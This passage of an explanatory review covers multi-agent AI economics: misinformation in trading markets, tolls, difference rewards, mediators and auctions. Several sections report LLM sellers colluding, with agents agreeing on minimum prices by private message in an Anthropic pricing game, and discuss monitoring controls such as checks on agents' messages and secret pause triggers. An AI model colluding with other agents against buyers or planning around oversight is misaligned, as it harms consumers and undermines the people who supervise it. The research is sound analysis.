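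Ross and colleagues then showed every trader eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. A trader that believes this and sees an estimate of 120 will value the asset at only 92 to 96, so at a price of 100 it will sell when it should buy. The average gap now grew with the number of AI traders. With only AI traders, it was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

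This result shows that misinformation does more damage when every trader receives and believes it, but not that greater capability makes the damage worse. All the traders saw the same false comments, so their errors would have been correlated even if the models had nothing else in common. Each market also contained copies of only one model, and the researchers did not vary the traders' similarity separately from the information they received. A direct test would give the same comments to groups of more and less similar models, or give different comments to different traders.

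### Steady markets that harm buyers

Prices can also harm people even when they hardly move. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used Google's Gemini Pro to study agents that choose quantities. Their main example is equivalent to a market where two firms produce at no cost and the price is 15 minus their total output. The table compares the Nash equilibrium with the outcome that maximizes the firms' joint profit. The buyers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

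| | Nash equilibrium | Highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each firm | 5 | 3.75 |
| Price | 5 | 7.50 |
| Profit of each firm | 25 | 28.1 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.1 |
| Total gain | 100 | 84.4 |

When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their immediate profit, the agents played best responses and reached the Nash equilibrium. When given a goal covering several rounds and a hint that both could gain, they cooperated. In one run, both agents began with an output of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other soon followed, and both were producing 3.75 by the fifth. As the last round approached, they increased output again.

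Yao and colleagues call the lower output the social optimum because they count only the agents' payoffs. If buyers' gains are included, cooperation lowers the total gain by about 16%, so individually optimal choices leave the two firms worse off as a group but make firms and buyers combined better off.

Cooperation also depended on the instructions. The researchers' sample prompt, from a related game about sharing network capacity, tells agents to signal cooperation, match it and punish exploitation. Behaviour was unstable when the prompt did not give the number of rounds. With more than two agents, behaviour was also erratic if they saw only total output, even though that was enough to calculate their profits.

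In Anthropic's pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny without communicating directly.

Anthropic describes both cases as collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, so the evidence for collusion depends on how far the observed prices were above the wholesale price of 10, which Anthropic does not report.

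A public price list can support high prices because competitors can respond to a cut at once. In the Agent Bazaar example comparing three firms, cutting the price from $2.00 to $1.90 earns a firm an extra $10.20 on the first day. If the others match the cut the next day and the price never recovers, the firm then loses $0.60 a day, which cancels the gain after 17 days. A firm that plans for a year should therefore keep its price, while one that looks only a day ahead should cut it. This difference in planning horizons may be one reason some AI sellers start price wars and others collude. Similar agents can also abandon cooperation together, as in another Anthropic experiment where agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

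### Agents that stop looking for something better

Prices can stay high even if no agent intends to cooperate. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that let AI agents choose their business strategies. Each agent has a long list of possible strategies, picks the one it expects to pay most and learns only from the results of strategies it has used. Neshenko and Ryall prove that such agents eventually reach a near "self-confirming equilibrium", in which each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts. Those forecasts are almost exactly right for the strategies the agent uses, but can remain wrong forever for strategies it hasn't tried.

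In the paper's example, two agents act as firms that can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units at a cost of 10 per unit. The price is 100 minus total output, but the agents observe it with some error. At first, both expect a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45, so both choose 22.5. The price is then 55, and their estimated profit from 22.5 units rises towards 959. If one agent produced 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn about 1,080, but its estimate for 30 remains at 778 because it never tries that output.

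Producing 22.5 units each is not a Nash equilibrium, since either firm could gain by producing more. But their ignorance benefits both of them at the buyers' expense. If both produced 30 units, each would earn about 882 and the price would be 40. The agents would have stayed at 30 if their first estimates had favored it, because 882 is higher than the 837 they expected from 22.5. The starting estimates therefore determine whether buyers pay 55 or 40.

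The Q-learning investors made the same kind of mistake when they stopped testing whether it paid to stay in the fund. Their wrong estimate caused needless redemptions, while the wrong estimate here keeps prices high. Neither group can correct its error without trying an option that looks worse.

Neshenko and Ryall argue that managers could restart the search by adding a new strategy to an agent's list, but may have little reason to. The search costs money, relearning takes time, and the disruption might start a price war. In their model, restarting the search is never worthwhile if managers think competition is at least as likely as a return to high profits. Producers in the Brock-Hommes market similarly stop paying for accurate forecasts when prices are steady, but this makes prices swing again.

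The lock-in result is a theorem about idealised agents, and Neshenko and Ryall did not test it on real AI systems. It assumes that agents correct their forecast for a strategy only after trying it. A language model that knows how prices depend on output can work out what an untried quantity would earn, as Yao and colleagues' agents did when they played best responses. Such an agent could discover that producing 30 units earns more than producing 22.5, and the firms would then stay at 22.5 only if they had another reason to.

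## Ways to reduce the loss

The hospital ward's channel can overload because too many devices transmit on average, or because the number transmitting swings around a correct average. Fees and rewards can correct the average, and making the devices' choices less similar or less abrupt reduces the swings. An institution that coordinates the devices can do both, but someone has to run it and the devices' owners have to accept it.

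### Charging for delay

A marginal-cost toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others, which is x hours on Pigou's narrow road. At the best split x is 1/2, so the toll should be worth half an hour. Time and toll together then come to x + 1/2 hours on the narrow road and 1 hour on the wide road. These are equal when half the drivers use each road, and the average journey time falls from 60 minutes to 45.

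The toll alone doesn't make drivers better off. Those on the narrow road save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour. The whole gain, a quarter of an hour per commuter, goes to whoever collects the toll. Commuters benefit if the city shares the revenue equally among them, whichever road they use. To set the toll, the city has to know how traffic affects delay and how much drivers would pay to save time.

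A fee can also correct average demand in the ward, where self-interest raises each device's probability of transmitting from 4/7 to 0.66. A fee of 0.65 points per transmission cancels the advantage of transmitting more often and makes 4/7 an equilibrium. The overload rate falls from 55% to 36%, and the average number of winners rises from 2.3 to 2.6. The remaining overloads come from the randomness of the coins, which the fee does not affect.

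### Paying agents for what they add

Difference rewards apply the same idea to agents that learn from rewards. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, pay each agent the group's result minus the result without that agent:

D = G(everyone) − G(everyone except this agent)

Wonderful life utility rewards each agent with the group's result minus the result the group would have had without that agent. It is named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as if he had never existed. The agent's choice does not affect the subtracted amount, so when a selfish learner raises its own reward, it raises the group's result by the same amount.

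Suppose the group's result on the ward is the number of messages delivered, and an overload blocks all of them. A device that holds back its message gets a difference reward of zero.

| Other devices transmitting | Messages delivered if this device holds back | Messages delivered if it transmits | Difference reward for transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

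Under Johnson's scoring, a fifth device loses nothing by transmitting alongside four others. With difference rewards it loses 4, so it does not transmit. But if six devices are already transmitting, none of them gains by stopping alone, because the other five still overload the channel. Difference rewards therefore do not help a group leave a bad state when several agents must change their actions together.

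Wolpert and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol problem in which 168 agents each choose one night of the week. A night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest when six people come. When the agents who came on a night shared its value equally, they spread out to about 24 a night. Every night was overcrowded, and the group's average reward was 3.25. With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 all came on the seventh. The average rose to 13.05, even though most agents came on a night that was worth almost nothing.

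Giving every agent the whole group's reward also makes selfish agents serve the group. However, each agent's effect on that reward is hard to detect among the effects of 167 others, and learning took more than 30 times as long.

Reducing the loss can also benefit individuals. *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer and Welch, 2008) describes a traffic simulation in which drivers produced poor results for the city when they pursued their own punctuality. When they pursued a modified version of that goal, results for the city improved and the drivers were also more punctual.

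The designer has to know what would have happened without each agent. In the bar problem, the designer can calculate this from a formula and the attendance on the agent's own night. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that designers must estimate the result when they cannot calculate it, and that the estimate can be badly wrong. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting units. The simulator could replay any moment with the same random events but without one unit's action. A score for fire damage was 26.6% when the whole team shared one reward and 20.9% with difference rewards calculated from these replays. When a learned model estimated each unit's contribution instead, the teams did no better than with the shared reward.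 Such models predicted the team's results well but overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same subtraction to train teams of AI agents. A developer can do this for its own team, but rival owners have little reason to train their agents to serve the group, so they would need to face real charges. The designer also has to decide what counts as a good result. For example, the score for the AI firms trained to keep markets stable left out the prices buyers paid.

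### Making choices less alike and less abrupt

A toll that corrects average traffic does not stop traffic from swinging between roads, and can make the swings worse. When drivers learn by multiplicative weights on two identical roads, the even split is stable while εN is below 4. On these roads, the delay a driver causes others equals the delay the driver suffers. A marginal-cost toll that adjusts to traffic therefore doubles the difference in cost between the roads. Drivers then react twice as strongly, and the even split is stable only while εN is below 2. A fixed toll leaves the strength of their reactions unchanged.

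Price changes can have the same effect in a market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes AI shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy or insurance company. If the surge in demand leads that company to raise its price, the agents all move to the next one, which then raises its price too.

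Staggering decisions weakens the reaction. If a random half of the drivers respond to each day's traffic, the daily correction is half as large, so the even split is stable up to an εN of 8. At an εN of 5.5, traffic could then stay evenly split instead of swinging between 90% and 10%.

Slowing agents down helps only if it makes them decide less often. In the Hogg-Huberman model with a gain of 3.4, agents that reconsider once a minute are stable if their information is less than 34 seconds old. If they reconsider every ten minutes, they are stable with information almost six minutes old. Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, so that other agents, companies and regulators have time to respond. But if agents keep deciding as often as before, the delay has the same effect as older information and could cause the swings it is meant to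 prevent.

Agents can also make less similar choices if they run on different models or, as in the server experiments, receive different random numbers. Among a hundred agents, lowering the correlation between each pair's choices from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the variance of total demand from 10.9 to 6.0 times what it would be if they chose independently. An organisation can vary its own models, but Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet nobody can check how many other agents use the same model.

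Random choice alone does not improve the average outcome, because agents have no reason to use the right probability. If every commuter on Pigou's roads tossed a fair coin, journeys would take 45 minutes on average, the lowest average possible. But anyone who ignored the coin and always took the narrow road would need only 30 minutes, so self-interested drivers would soon fill it again.

### Mediators

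Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should influence which AI agents people deploy. A mediator can ban some choices, attach payments to others, recommend actions or control what information people receive.

In one of their examples, two companies negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which gives it a larger share of the deal. The table shows three of the eight possible combinations, with invented payoffs.

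| Choices | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use cheap models, and the second uses the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both use cheap models without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first row is the only Nash equilibrium, although both companies would do better in the second row. If a mediator bans the tool, the third row becomes the equilibrium. That row has the highest total, but the second company loses 0.05, so it would opt out of a voluntary ban. The first company gains 0.72, so it could pay the second company to accept the ban.

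A mediator can also recommend actions. In another example, two companies must choose the same format for their agents' messages, but each prefers a different one. If they choose independently at random, their total payoff at equilibrium is 1.8. If a mediator tosses a coin to pick one format and recommends it to both, the total is 8 and neither company gains by disobeying.

A shared coin works very badly on the ward, where devices need to make different choices. A mediator could instead pick four devices at random in each round and tell only those to transmit. No device has a reason to disobey, because the chosen ones win and the others would gain nothing by joining them. Demand is always four, and each device wins 57% of rounds, compared with about a third when devices choose independently at equilibrium. The recommendations correct average demand and stop it from fluctuating, but the mediator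 must know the capacity and which devices are present.

A promised payment can sometimes reduce the loss without ever being paid. In the message-format example, the mediator could promise the first company a bonus of 6 if it chooses its favourite format and the second company doesn't. The first company then prefers that format whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too and the mediator never has to pay. The promise works only if both companies believe it.

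### A test of eight arrangements

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways to protect a simulated market from cheating. Eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Producing a unit cost 1, and consuming a needed unit was worth 3. Agents bartered with 7 to 9 neighbours but could cheat by taking the goods offered and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents to care only about their own gain. From round 51 they added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

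The table shows the average honest agent's total gain over 200 rounds. Agents could send messages in every condition.

| Arrangement | How it works | Total gain | Compared with messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it | 1,556 | +29% |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop trading partners and seek new ones | 1,352 | +12% |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 | +7% |
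| Messages only | No formal rules | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | Both sides sign, and a breach costs 6 | 1,130 | −7% |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's record | 1,105 | −9% |
| Court | Victims pay a fee to complain | 852 | −30% |
| Sanctions | Agents pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 | −43% |

Mediation's advantage over messages alone grew from 13% in the first 50 rounds to 44% in the last 50, when cheats were most common. Contracts did poorly because they took several steps and agents often refused to sign. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 8,330 with mediation. Sanctions failed because agents left the burden of punishment to others, just as they do with accurate forecasting and learning.

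Formal rules therefore helped only when they were easy to use and put little burden on honest agents. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also cite an earlier test with simpler games, in which contracts were among the most effective arrangements. Inequality was higher with mediation (0.22) than with the regulator (0.07), on a scale where 0 means perfect equality.

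The mediator in this market was free, honest and always available, which a real one might not be. The experiment concerned cheating between pairs of traders, so it does not show whether a mediator would prevent language-model agents from overloading a server or making prices swing.

### Auctions with equal budgets

When requests are free, as in the race for compute, each agent gains by asking for as much as possible. An auction makes large requests expensive and sells only the capacity that exists. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which every user gets the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents use to bid for computing power, data or priority.

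The aim is to pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining money to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and a place on a server tonight is worth 80 credits to the first and 30 to the second. If the first buys it for 50, the place and the remaining 50 credits are worth 130 to that user but only 80 to the second, who still has 100 credits, so neither would swap. Any price from 30 to 80 passes the test.

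Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because more capable agents may bid better or make better use of what they buy. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other protection. No experiment supports the proposal. Similar agents might also all bid for the same popular hour. The auction would then prevent an overload, but prices could still swing.

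### Who can enforce the rules

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, list controls for each kind of failure and say who could apply them. These are the main controls when different organisations' agents share a platform.

| Problem | Controls | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Prices, quotas, rationing and automatic pauses | The platform operator, with usage limits that all owners agree on |
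| Agents react in unison | Delays before trades, monitoring and automatic pauses | The platform operator |
| Sellers' agents collude | Checks on messages and reasoning, and a search for matching price changes | Owners, under a binding agreement, and the platform operator |

If one organisation owns all the agents, it can impose such controls. If the agents have different owners, Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails, because agents that respect a limit lose out to those that do not. Owners have even less reason to prevent collusion, since it usually benefits them. The rules therefore have to apply to everyone on the platform. Reid and colleagues also want the triggers for automatic pauses to be secret so that agents cannot plan around them.

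On the open internet, no one can make every agent follow such rules or halt trading on all platforms at once. Nobody issues identities that everyone trusts, so one owner can pose as many users. In an auction that gives 100 users equal budgets, someone who registered ten times would hold 9% of the currency instead of 1%. Quotas per user and votes on rules have the same weakness.

The controls mostly come from experience with financial markets and shared resources such as irrigation systems and fisheries. Reid and colleagues did not test them on AI agents. They leave policymakers to decide whether governments should intervene where no company or platform can.

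### Whom a mediator serves

A mediator that helps its members may harm everyone else. In Yao and colleagues' two-firm market, a mediator that maximised the firms' joint profit would cut output, and buyers would lose more than the firms gained. It is therefore safer to let devices that share a channel coordinate than to let competing sellers do so. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest counting affected outsiders as players in the game, but someone must decide who counts as affected and how much weight to give their losses.

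The mediator also gains power, because a platform that recommends actions or decides what each agent learns can favour itself. The mathematics of steering agents through information applies equally whether the platform pursues social welfare or its own profit. Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to explain their interventions.

They also discuss the objection that markets correct themselves and that interference can reduce innovation and variety. They accept that some interactions need no mediator and call for research into when one would help. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic study in which competition without central control was essential for the best social result.

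### When inaccurate estimates help

Institutions that depend on their members also have to get started. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group of 20 people who share a resource. Each can take without contributing, contribute at a cost of 1, or contribute and also monitor others. The expected fine for not contributing is 5 times the share of people who monitor, so it matches the cost of contributing only when four people monitor. With fewer monitors, people do better by not contributing, and the institution fails to form even though everyone would benefit from it.

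Anagnou and colleagues then gave each person a different estimate of the expected fine, between a quarter and four times the true value. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common, yet the institution could start with fewer initial supporters. If two people monitor, for example, the true expected fine is 0.5. Someone who knows this does not contribute, but someone who thinks the fine is more than twice that does. If enough people overestimate the fine this much, the institution can grow until the true expected fine is large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

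The errors raise the average estimate, although Anagnou and colleagues call them unbiased. Multiplying the true value by four adds three times that value, while dividing it by four removes only three quarters of it. If half the multipliers are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1 and the other half between 1 and 4, the average estimate is 56% too high. In a separate test, the institution also formed more easily when everyone overestimated the fine by 50%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from exaggerated fear of punishment rather than from variety of opinion.

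Reducing uncertainty still does not always help. Accurate estimates would keep these people from starting an institution that benefits them all, just as more accurate estimates of payoffs can destabilise the Hogg-Huberman model. But the effect of errors depends on their kind. When Anagnou and colleagues added or subtracted a random amount instead of multiplying, the group could suddenly start cooperating but could also stop. The model also assumes that the institution is good for its members. If monitors keep the shared resource for themselves, the same errors could lead people to join an institution that harms them, and better information might help them leave.
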